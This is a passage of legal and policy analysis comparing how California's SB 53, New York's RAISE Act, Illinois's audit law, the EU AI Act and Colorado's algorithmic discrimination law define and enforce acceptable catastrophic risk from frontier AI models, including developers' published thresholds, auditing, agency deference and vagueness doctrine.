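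There are good reasons to start by leaving the judgement to developers. A developer has the model, the test results and the staff who understand them, and it can change a threshold in weeks, while a legislature would need a year. When nobody yet knows the right threshold, several developers trying different ones will also produce more evidence than one guess written into statute.

When a developer sets its own risk threshold, a strict one costs it money, while a lax one mostly endangers other people. In established risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it identifies and analyses particular risks. SB 53 doesn't require that order, so a developer can see a model's test results, decide that its threshold was too cautious, and change it. It has 30 days to publish the change, and it could argue that a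 release in the meantime complied with the amended framework.

Outsiders may not see the whole threshold either. A developer may redact its published framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Some redactions are sensible, because a detailed test for dangerous virology skills might help an attacker.

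### The published thresholds compared

Several large developers had published frameworks before SB 53 took effect. The 2025 versions, some since revised, had quite different tests for biological and chemical weapons.

| Developer and document | Test for biological or chemical weapons |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | The model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what tools available in 2021 offered, to create known threats |
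| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use such weapons |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | The model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help, in set scenarios, to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe |
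| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries |

None of these tests refers to the yearly probability of a disaster, so the company could not apply its one-in-100,000 estimate to any of them. It would have to decide whether the model's help to a novice was "meaningful" or "significant", the same kind of question the statute left open with "material".

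The word "uniquely" makes Meta's threshold harder to reach than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. If other tools already let someone carry out the attack, a new model that made it easier might not enable it "uniquely". SB 53 is stricter, because a developer can discount information only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model.

OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53 sets the bar for "catastrophic risk" much lower, at more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A framework built only around OpenAI's figures might have no threshold for a model that could carry out a $5 billion cyberattack on its own, though the risk of such an attack could be catastrophic under the statute. Because SB 53 uses the defined term "catastrophic risk" when it refers to capability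 thresholds, a company probably has to cover harms between the statute's figures and its own. The text does not settle whether the company may set a looser threshold for those harms.

xAI's limit of 1 in 20 is the easiest to check, since an outsider with the list of queries could run them and count the answers. It says little about danger, however. If a model answers just under 1 in 20 restricted queries and each attempt is independent, somebody who rephrases a question 20 times has about a 64 percent chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20). The limit also depends on which queries xAI puts on the list. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests are much closer to what people fear, but two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model had passed them.

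### Independent grades

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

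The totals are low partly because of the criteria chosen. These follow a proposal that SaferAI researchers helped write, and an industry a few years old will compare poorly with nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality. They finished before SB 53 took effect, so the frameworks that companies rewrote for the law might score differently.

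Their result on risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, depends less on the scoring criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its tolerance, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several companies also measured risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If each company may relax its requirements when another does, standards across the industry can fall without any company breaking its own framework.

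The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the strict liability bill, grades companies on their safety practices as well as their documents. In July 2025, its highest grade was a C+, which went to Anthropic.

SB 53 may encourage vagueness, because a company can face a penalty for breaking its own framework. Suppose one company promises not to release a model if more than two out of ten novices complete a dangerous laboratory step with its help. Another promises that it "may consider" delaying a release if the risk is severe. Four out of ten novices succeed in each company's tests, and both companies release their models. The first has broken its promise and could owe up to $1 million, while the second probably has not broken its promise. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation of a framework "remains legally unclear", which makes a precise promise even riskier.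 A legislature could correct this by requiring thresholds that an outsider can measure, even if it let each company choose the level.

### Auditors and the standard behind the promise

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The yearly audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

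To protect the auditor's independence, the final text from the Illinois General Assembly bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict note-taking and copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

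The weakness is that the auditor does not have to assess whether the thresholds are strict enough. The report must cover the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the section on frameworks and disclosure.

Cooley, advising companies on the act, takes a broader view and expects audits to involve judgements about model safety, catastrophic risk and whether safeguards work. Auditors may well consider these things, because they cannot tell whether a company "implemented" a safeguard without some idea of what it was supposed to do. But the act does not require them to reject a lenient threshold, and a company paying for its audit will probably raise this if the auditor objects to one.

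The ban on misleading statements gives the auditor one way to consider the standard itself, because the ban is in the same section and so falls within the audit. If the company has published a statement that its model poses no catastrophic risk, the auditor has to consider whether that statement is materially false, and so whether a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of an epidemic is "material". The Illinois auditor would measure property damage the same way as a Californian court, because the final act also excludes lost equity value.

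The auditor also has to decide what "substantially complied" means. If a company promised 50 tests before each release and ran 47, her answer will depend on which three are missing, since they could be the tests for pathogens. She therefore has to weigh the importance of each promise, even if she never questions its content.

Vague promises are also hard to audit. Under American attestation standards, an accountant may report on whether a company meets a set of criteria only if the criteria are suitable, which includes being objective and measurable. An auditor could test xAI's 1-in-20 limit under those standards, but she would struggle with a promise to act if risk became "severe" and might have to report that she could not reach a conclusion. If auditors did this often, they would put more pressure on companies to write clear thresholds than the statute does.

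The usual worry about auditors is that clients choose and pay them. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. The Illinois rule on financial interests may not remove an auditor's incentive to please a developer in order to be rehired the next year. Few people have the technical skill to audit a frontier developer, and many of them have worked for one.

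Two California bills from the 2025–26 session suggest other designs. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 originally would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers that met the bodies' own safety standards. Certification would have given a developer a defence to some claims for injury or damage. Because such a body would have written the standard, it would examine the standard as well as the developer's promise. But developers might choose the most lenient body unless the attorney general were willing to withdraw its approval. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 originally would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct. That would help to keep out unqualified or conflicted auditors, but an honest auditor could still certify that a company had kept a weak promise. Lawmakers amended both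 bills, so the original versions are more useful as options for drafters than as a guide to current duties.

### New York's rulemaking office

An agency can set the threshold itself and apply it to everyone before anybody faces a penalty. Among the states with frontier laws, only New York has created an office with a general power to make rules under its law. The New York State Legislature authorised the office, which is in the Department of Financial Services, to adopt regulations "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". The office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, for example on what happens after an incident. According to Davis Polk (2026), regulations must go through notice and comment, so the office publishes a draft and the public can respond before it becomes binding.

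New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles thresholds and safeguards, while California requires only a description of how the developer approaches them. The office could use New York's wording to make a rule that a threshold is detailed enough only if it names a test and a result. It could also define "material", perhaps by adopting the balance of probability and magnitude from securities law and giving worked examples. Both rules would make a company's choices easier to criticise, though neither would set how much risk it may run.

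So far the state has dealt mostly with administration. In September Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) and said she would explore ways to build on the Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. By late November the state had opened a registration portal. Its guidance said summaries of internal-use risk assessments were due 30 days after the end of each quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT is not known to have proposed a rule on "material", "foreseeable" or the content of thresholds.

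The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety frameworks. The centre could judge whether a threshold is too lax, which the Illinois auditor has no duty to do. A company would owe no penalty merely for a lax threshold, but published criticism could embarrass it, and an injured person could use that criticism in a negligence case as evidence that the company knew of a better practice.

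The agencies in California and Illinois have less to do, and neither can give "material" a binding definition. California's Department of Technology reviews who counts as a frontier developer each year and considers thresholds in international standards and federal law, according to Goodwin. The Illinois emergency management agency will recommend updates to the act each year from 2029.

New York has also split the work in a way that could leave the word's meaning unsettled. DIGIT writes the rules and can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register properly. The attorney general, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, brings the cases about frameworks, incident reports and misleading statements, and a court decides them. If DIGIT doesn't define the word, the attorney general will have to argue for a meaning, and the company won't know whether the court accepts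 it until the case ends.

An agency can lack staff, come to depend on the companies for information, or change course after an election. The law also limits what it may decide, and New York's limits are fairly strict. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health council's indoor smoking rules. The council had a broad mandate over public health, but after legislators had repeatedly failed to agree on a smoking bill, it had weighed health against business interests on its own and exempted bars and others. The court held that such choices belonged to the legislature.

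DIGIT would have a problem under *Boreali* if it used its rulemaking power to prohibit releases above some level of risk. The legislature removed such a ban in March 2026, so the office would be reviving a policy lawmakers had just rejected. A rule on what a framework must contain is much safer, because the Act already requires the framework and the office would be filling in details.

### Courts and the weight of an agency's reading

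Courts can always have the final say, and in California they may be the only public bodies that ever interpret "material" with binding effect. A judge hears both sides, has no commercial interest in the answer and must give reasons. But courts can rule only when someone brings a case, and even then the attorney general may settle or a whistleblower suit may end without a ruling on whether the risk was material. Years could pass before a judge answers that question, which a company's lawyers face at every release.

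When an agency has interpreted a statute, a court has to decide how much weight to give its reading. For forty years, under a case called *Chevron*, federal courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. In that case, herring fishermen objected to a rule that made them pay for government observers on their boats, though the fisheries statute did not clearly allow it.

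The Court left room for statutes that, on their best reading, give the agency discretion. Congress can authorise the agency to define a term, or have it regulate under a word that "leaves agencies with flexibility". The Court gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples. The judge then decides how far the discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it, without substituting her own choice.

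After *Loper Bright*, courts resolve ambiguities in federal statutes themselves, but an open evaluative word such as "reasonable" can still give an agency discretion. If Congress passed a frontier AI law telling an agency to require "reasonable" safeguards, the agency could probably choose between a two-week and a four-week testing period, and a court would review only whether it had good reasons for its choice. By contrast, the court would decide for itself whether stolen model weights count as "property". An evaluative word alone is not enough, because a ban on "unreasonable risk" that only courts enforce gives no agency any discretion.

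A flexible word such as "appropriate" still limits what an agency can do. *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), which *Loper Bright* cites, concerned a statute that told the EPA to regulate power plants' hazardous emissions if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA decided to regulate without considering cost. It estimated the cost at $9.6 billion a year and the measurable benefits from cutting those pollutants at only $4 million to $6 million, although it put the benefits from other pollution the rule would also cut at tens of billions. The Court held that an agency could not reasonably call a regulation appropriate while ignoring its cost. An agency that regulated AI under the word "appropriate" would therefore have to consider what the public loses when a useful model is delayed.

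*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute that governs federal agencies, so state courts can follow their own approach. California's leading case is *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), in which the tax board relied on short notes by its lawyers, published in a guide, to tax musical instruments that Yamaha had given away as promotions. The California Supreme Court distinguished an agency's opinion about what a statute means from a rule the agency makes under power delegated by the legislature. Courts uphold such a rule if it is within that power and reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. The weight they give an opinion depends on the circumstances, such as whether the subject is technical, whether senior officials considered the opinion carefully and whether the agency has been consistent.

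SB 53 gives no agency the power to define "catastrophic risk". If the Office of Emergency Services published a note saying that a one-in-10,000 yearly chance is material, a Californian court would treat it as an opinion. The technical subject would be a reason to give the note weight, but the office would have little experience of judging such odds. A developer's lawyers could reasonably advise that the note was worth following, though not binding.

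New York's courts follow *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual* (1980), in which the Court of Appeals explained that judges should generally defer to an agency when applying a statute takes specialised knowledge of a field or an evaluation of factual data, but need not when the question is simply what the words mean. The court rejected the Superintendent of Insurance's regulation on calculating lost earnings under car insurance law because the question was what the statute meant. The Superintendent's department has since become part of the Department of Financial Services, where DIGIT now sits.

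Under this approach, a court would treat two questions about "material" differently. It could overrule DIGIT on whether the word refers to probability alone or to probability weighed against magnitude, because that looks like a question of interpretation. It would probably accept any rational answer from DIGIT on whether a particular test result shows that a model could help novices make a pathogen, because that takes expertise. A legislature that wants DIGIT to prevail on both could authorise it in the statute to define the term.

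### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU has gone further than any American state towards giving a regulator the power to question a company's judgement of which risks are acceptable. The AI Act's term is "systemic risk", which it defines without a casualty figure. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's maker to the businesses that build on it and their customers. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

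The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk is broader than California's definition of catastrophic risk in almost every respect. A model that systematically manipulated voters could pose a systemic risk even if nobody died and no property was lost. The terms "significant" and "society as a whole" are at least as open to interpretation as "material". Drafters would have good reason to worry about such a definition if it directly triggered a penalty.

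The Act uses a test separate from this open standard to decide which models are covered. The test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission, the EU's executive, can designate models below 10^25 operations. So a company usually knows whether it is covered without interpreting "society as a whole". A covered company must assess and mitigate systemic risks, whereas California requires it only to follow its own framework.

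A duty to mitigate needs a stopping point, because a company can nearly always do a little more. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets that point at risks that are "acceptable". Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

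Under that chapter, the company writes its own risk acceptance criteria, but it has to do so in a set form:

1. For each systemic risk it identifies, it defines tiers in terms of what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, it may use another criterion.
2. It describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and includes a safety margin.
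3. It justifies why using them in this way keeps the risk acceptable.
4. It goes ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

This demands much more than SB 53 does of the company with the one-in-100,000 estimate, which could not simply publish the estimate and release the model. It would have to state a measurable tier for biological weapons, explain why a model below that tier is safe enough, and withhold the model if it failed the company's own test. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

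The company could still choose a generous tier, and the Code does not fix a level of risk that is too high. But a regulator with enforcement powers reads the justification. As Stelling and colleagues note, signatories supply their frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines go up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3 percent is $600 million, compared with SB 53's ceiling of $1 million per violation.

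The Commission has nearly the final say on what is "acceptable", though it has to respond to a company's criterion and has not published its own. Providers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. On complex technical assessments, those courts usually check for manifest error rather than redo the analysis, so an expert judgement by the AI Office that a tier was set too high would be hard to overturn.

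Under this arrangement, the AI Office could accept a weak criterion and outsiders might never find out. The Office has to judge documents by companies with far more specialists than it has, and officials may hesitate to deny European businesses a leading model. The public also sees less than it does in California, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. If the Office published its reasons for accepting or rejecting criteria, without the dangerous details, companies and critics could see what standard it applied.

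American legislators could borrow the European arrangement. Under a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a substantially similar safety protocol would meet the bill's own requirement if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. Illinois would benefit from the AI Office's scrutiny without paying for it, but would leave the judgement to officials whom Illinois voters cannot remove and who need to consider only risks to Europe.

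### "Acceptable" residual risk in Article 9

The word "acceptable" also appears in Article 9 of the AI Act, which concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants or controlling critical infrastructure. Makers of these systems will have to manage risk so that the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after precautions, "is judged to be acceptable". The drafters did not specify who makes this judgement. In practice the maker will usually decide first, often using technical standards from European standards bodies, and a national authority may later disagree.

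In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (2023), Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino argued that the Commission's draft requirement for makers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" was unworkable if taken literally, because a maker can almost always spend more on some further precaution. A maker of hiring software, for example, could always test on another thousand applicants. A rule that nobody can fully obey gives no real guidance about when to stop, so companies and standards bodies would decide that themselves while appearing to answer a technical question.

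They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, under which residual risk had to be "reasonably" judged acceptable. That word would bring in considerations from negligence law and from the EU's rules on medical devices, under which a manufacturer weighs a device's risks against its benefits to patients. It would also make clear that someone was making a value judgement. Lawmakers left "reasonably" out of the final text. For precautions in a system's design, they replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible", which still does not explicitly allow for cost.

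Fraser and Bello y Villarino seem right that an openly evaluative word is better than a technical phrase that hides the evaluation. But reasonableness is harder to apply to frontier models than to medical devices, partly because the lack of good figures that makes Hand's formula unreliable is a problem here too. Also, the patients who bear the risk of a medical device receive its benefit, whereas most of the people at risk from an epidemic would get nothing from the company.

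They also argue that judgements of acceptability need civic legitimacy, through detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and real input from the people affected. Neither a developer's framework nor an auditor's report provides that, however competent its writers. Notice-and-comment rulemaking provides some of it. A resident of Buffalo could send DIGIT her view of what counts as a material risk before the office adopted a rule, and the office would have to consider it. She has no comparable chance to influence a threshold that a company sets for itself, or a criterion that it sends to Brussels.

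A drafter who accepted this argument could still let developers propose the threshold, since they know their models best. The statute would require them to propose a measurable one before testing begins, let an agency reject it with published reasons, and have auditors check compliance with whatever the agency allowed. The agency would need enough experts to challenge a company's figures. Large developers, rather than taxpayers, could pay for these experts through fees like those New York and Illinois already charge to cover their administrative costs.

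## Checking whether the term is too vague to enforce

A developer facing a penalty under a word like "unreasonable" can argue, regardless of how safe its model is, that the word is too unclear for the state to punish anyone under it. The US Constitution forbids federal and state governments to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and courts hold that a law can violate this rule by being too vague. A court that accepts the argument calls the provision void for vagueness and refuses to enforce it.

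The vagueness doctrine rests on two concerns. People need fair notice of what a law forbids, and officials need a standard to follow, since without one they can use the law against whomever they dislike. In 1972 the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance in Jacksonville, Florida, that let police arrest "rogues and vagabonds" and people who wandered about without a lawful purpose. Police had used it against four people who were driving to a nightclub.

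Courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that regulate business. The leading case is *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), in which an Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. A shop that sold pipes and rolling papers sued before the village had enforced the rule against it, and lost. The Court reasoned that businesses can be expected to read the laws that affect them, and can often ask an official what a law means. It also allowed more vagueness where the penalty was civil, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe, and thought that requiring a violator to have acted knowingly could make up for some unclear wording. A law that might discourage protected speech has to be clearer.

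The shop had also asked the Court to strike down the whole ordinance, and the Court answered that it could do so only if the ordinance was vague in all its applications. In 2015 the Court rejected the idea that one clear case is enough to save a vague law. But a company whose own conduct is plainly covered still has little chance of winning by pointing to harder cases. For example, if its staff had estimated a one-in-ten yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, it could hardly argue that "material" is unclear.

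### Cases on evaluative words

During and after the First World War, a federal law made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. The government prosecuted a St. Louis grocery company for selling a 100-pound bag of sugar for $19.50. In *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery* (1921), the Supreme Court struck down the provision because it forbade no definite act. A grocer could not know whether a jury would judge his price by his costs, his rivals' prices or his customers' wages. Four years later the Court refused to let a buyer use the same provision to escape a contract for overpriced sugar, so a standard with no content is unenforceable in civil cases too.

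The Court had taken a more relaxed view in *Nash v. United States* (1913). The defendants ran a turpentine and rosin business and faced prison under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which courts had read to forbid only "undue" restraints of trade. They argued that nobody could tell in advance which restraints were undue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that a person's fate often depends on "estimating rightly, that is, as the jury subsequently estimates it, some matter of degree". In homicide, for example, the same act may be murder, manslaughter or an accident depending on how dangerous it was. The Court rejected the vagueness challenge to the Sherman Act but reversed the convictions for other reasons.

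*Cohen* and *Nash* are hard to reconcile on wording alone, since "undue" is no more precise than "unreasonable". The *Cohen* Court explained the difference by saying that in the earlier cases the statute's text or its subject had supplied some standard. Courts had, for instance, spent centuries deciding which restraints of trade were improper. This explanation is only partly convincing, because contract law had long required a buyer to pay a "reasonable price" when the parties had named none. Perhaps the real difference was that the food law applied to every sale of every necessity, at a time when prices changed by the week.

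In *United States v. National Dairy* (1963), the Court upheld a criminal ban on selling at "unreasonably low prices for the purpose of destroying competition". The company had allegedly sold milk below cost around Kansas City to ruin smaller dairies. "Unreasonably low" looks as vague as the phrase in *Cohen*, but prosecutors had to prove the company's purpose as well. The Court also limited its ruling to sales below cost with no legitimate commercial reason, and did not decide what else the words might cover.

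The two most recent cases concern the word "risk". Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun illegally, and a federal law raised his minimum sentence to 15 years if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies. The law's definition of a violent felony included any crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". One of Johnson's earlier convictions was for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun. Under earlier rulings, judges had to ignore what he had done with the shotgun and imagine the ordinary case of the crime.

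In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court struck down a clause of the Armed Career Criminal Act covering crimes that present "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary case of a crime and then decide whether its risk was serious enough, and the Court held that both steps left them guessing. An ordinary burglary might be a break-in at an occupied house at night or an empty one in the afternoon, and no evidence could show which was ordinary. The Court had spent nine years trying to find a workable test. It did not doubt the validity of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to "real-world conduct", because juries judge such things all the time.

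*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) applied the same reasoning to a law for deporting immigrants who had committed crimes involving a "substantial risk" of force. James Dimaya, a lawful resident from the Philippines, had two burglary convictions. Although deportation is a civil matter, the Court applied the strict test because the consequences are so severe.

### A checklist

These cases suggest five questions about an evaluative term.

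1. Is the penalty civil or criminal, and if it is civil, how severe is it?
2. Must the state prove that the defendant knew or intended something?
3. Does the term apply to what the defendant did, or to an imagined case?
4. Have courts already given the words a meaning in a similar setting?
5. Can an official clarify the term before anyone faces a penalty?

No single answer decides a case. *Nash* upheld a criminal statute, and *Dimaya* struck down a civil one.

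| Question | SB 53, "catastrophic risk" | RAISE Act's removed ban, "unreasonable risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Civil, up to $1 million | Civil, up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| Knowledge | No general requirement, but a defence for honest and reasonable statements | None |
| Real or imagined | Mostly real conduct, such as missing documents and broken commitments | A real release, judged by a forecast |
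| Established usage | Yes for "foreseeable" and "material" | Yes, but with several meanings |
| Clarifying official | None with binding power | None until the amendments that removed the ban |

SB 53 would probably survive a vagueness challenge, because few of its duties depend on what "catastrophic risk" means. The ban on false statements does, but it also uses the word "material", which has a long record in securities law. People go to prison for lying to investors about material facts, so it would be odd if the same word were too vague for a civil fine.

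The best argument against SB 53 is that it regulates speech. A company unsure whether a one-in-100,000 chance is material might keep quiet about its models for fear of saying something misleading, and the Supreme Court has required more precision from laws that might discourage speech in this way. But the company has to publish its assessments anyway, so staying quiet is also risky, and the good-faith defence protects a careful guess that proves wrong.

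New York's ban is a closer case because it depended entirely on the undefined word "unreasonable." It differs from the price law in *Cohen* because the word applied only to risks of harm above a stated size and had a long history in negligence law. The lack of one settled meaning is a weakness, though *Nash* suggests that disagreement about borderline cases does not necessarily make a legal standard void.

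The ban would have been less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge with a knowledge requirement, such as one limiting penalties to developers that were aware of an unreasonable risk and ignored it. But a company that avoids testing its model learns less about the danger and is harder to convict. A legislature could instead use negligence law's test of what the company knew or should have known. That test would protect the ban less, but it would tie the penalty to evidence that existed on the day of release.

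The harm from a vague term also depends on the remedy. Vagueness harms a company less when the attorney general asks a court to stop a release, because the company learns what the law requires before it pays anything. Fair notice matters most when the company faces a $10 million penalty for a past release.

### Whether a forecast is real conduct

*Johnson* distinguishes real conduct from imagined cases, and a developer's forecast about its own model involves both. The company releases an actual model, but the epidemic it might lead to has not happened and probably never will.

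One argument for treating a release as real conduct is that every judgement of risk concerns something that might have happened. A man who fires a gun into a crowd and hits nobody can still be guilty of endangering people, and the jury has to consider whom the bullets could have hit. The problem in *Johnson* was that judges had to ignore the facts. In a case about a release, the court could look at the actual model, its test results, its filters and the customers who would have access to it, rather than imagine the ordinary frontier model.

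The opposing argument starts with the need to imagine an attacker. A company might estimate a 1-in-100 chance that a group tries to use its model for a biological attack in a given year, a 1-in-10 chance that the group gets past the filters, and a 1-in-100 chance that it then succeeds in the laboratory. Multiplied together, these give 1 in 100,000. If the imagined group has better scientists, with a 1-in-10 chance of success in the laboratory, the estimate becomes 1 in 10,000. Choosing between the two groups looks like choosing between the night burglar and the afternoon burglar in *Johnson*. The court would then also have to make the second guess from that case, about how much risk is too much.

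*International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914) supports this side better than *Johnson* does. Kentucky punished companies that combined to sell goods above their "real value", which its courts took to mean the price in a fair and normal market. A maker of farm machinery had to work out what farmers would have paid in a market that didn't exist. Holmes, who had written *Nash* a year earlier, wrote that to demand such a prediction "is to exact gifts that mankind does not possess", and the Court struck the law down.

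The first argument seems stronger, but only for some ways of writing the law. The company can investigate each of the three steps. It can hire people to attack its filters and watch novices try the laboratory work, and experts can tell a court whether the imagined attacker was a sensible assumption. Judges in *Johnson* had nothing comparable to investigate, and nobody could have checked Kentucky's imaginary market either.

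A law that punished a company for any forecast that turned out too low would come close to demanding foresight that Holmes thought nobody had. A law that requires the company to forecast carefully and act sensibly on the result regulates conduct in the ordinary sense. SB 53 is mostly of this second kind, since it covers what the company assessed, published and promised. New York's ban could be read either way, and a court that wanted to save it would probably have read "unreasonable" to refer to what a careful developer would have known.

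### xAI's challenge in Colorado

The only prominent vagueness claim against a broad state AI law so far concerns discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. Colorado passed SB 24-205 in 2024 to regulate AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. The law required developers to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". On April 9, 2026, before the law had taken effect, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) includes claims about vagueness, free speech, interstate commerce and equal protection.

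In its vagueness claim, xAI objects that "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" have no definition, but it also objects to terms that the legislature did define. For example, the law exempted efforts to "redress historical discrimination", and xAI asks how far back the history goes and whether it includes prejudice against Irish immigrants in the 19th century. It also asks how general a "general statement" about a system's uses must be.

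The vagueness argument about reasonable care is weak. If those words were too vague to support a civil penalty of $20,000 per violation, much of American negligence law would be open to the same objection. The argument about historical discrimination is stronger, because courts have no settled test for it and its meaning determines whether a given hiring programme is lawful.

xAI's other complaint is that Colorado gave the attorney general sole power to enforce the law and also the power to write rules explaining it. He could then, in xAI's view, use the law against his political opponents. *Hoffman Estates* points the other way, because it counted an official's ability to clarify a law in the law's favour. Published rules bind the attorney general as well as the companies, and they make it harder to treat two similar companies differently. The worry is more serious in the period before any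 rules exist, when the same official can sue and decide what he thinks the words mean.

On April 24 the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. Its complaint alleges a violation of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), so only xAI is making the vagueness claim. Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement because all the parties had asked him to. They had said lawmakers might replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

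The order, which appears in full in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, bars Weiser from even investigating violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, including violations of any replacement law from the same legislative session. If a company broke the new rules in January 2027 while the court was still considering the request, he could not pursue it for that violation, even after the ruling.

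Colorado replaced the law when Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14. The new act's main requirements apply from January 1, 2027. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the yearly impact assessments and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days (Jones Walker, *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone*, 2026). Companies must instead tell people when an automated tool is involved in an important decision, and give them an explanation and a chance for human review if the decision goes against them. The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but Polis and Weiser had been asking for changes since 2024.

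The rewrite removed several of the phrases that xAI had attacked but added a new evaluative one, because the act applies only when a tool is used to "materially influence" a decision. An employer who glances at a computer's ranking of applicants after choosing one has probably not been materially influenced, while one who interviews only the top five probably has. Many cases fall between these two.

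This time the legislature required the attorney general to adopt clarifying rules before the act takes effect, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) describes a framework in the October draft for deciding when influence is material. Kelley Drye (2026) notes that the bill as introduced also gave companies 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general could sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. Such a warning serves much of the purpose of a definition, because the company learns how the attorney general interprets the term while it can still comply.

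Weiser's office has also said that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected that this promise does not bind later enforcement and leaves "egregious" unexplained. Constitutional law supports him, since the Supreme Court has refused to uphold an invalid statute merely because the government promised to use it responsibly. The promise would carry more legal weight in a binding rule, which the Chamber requested.

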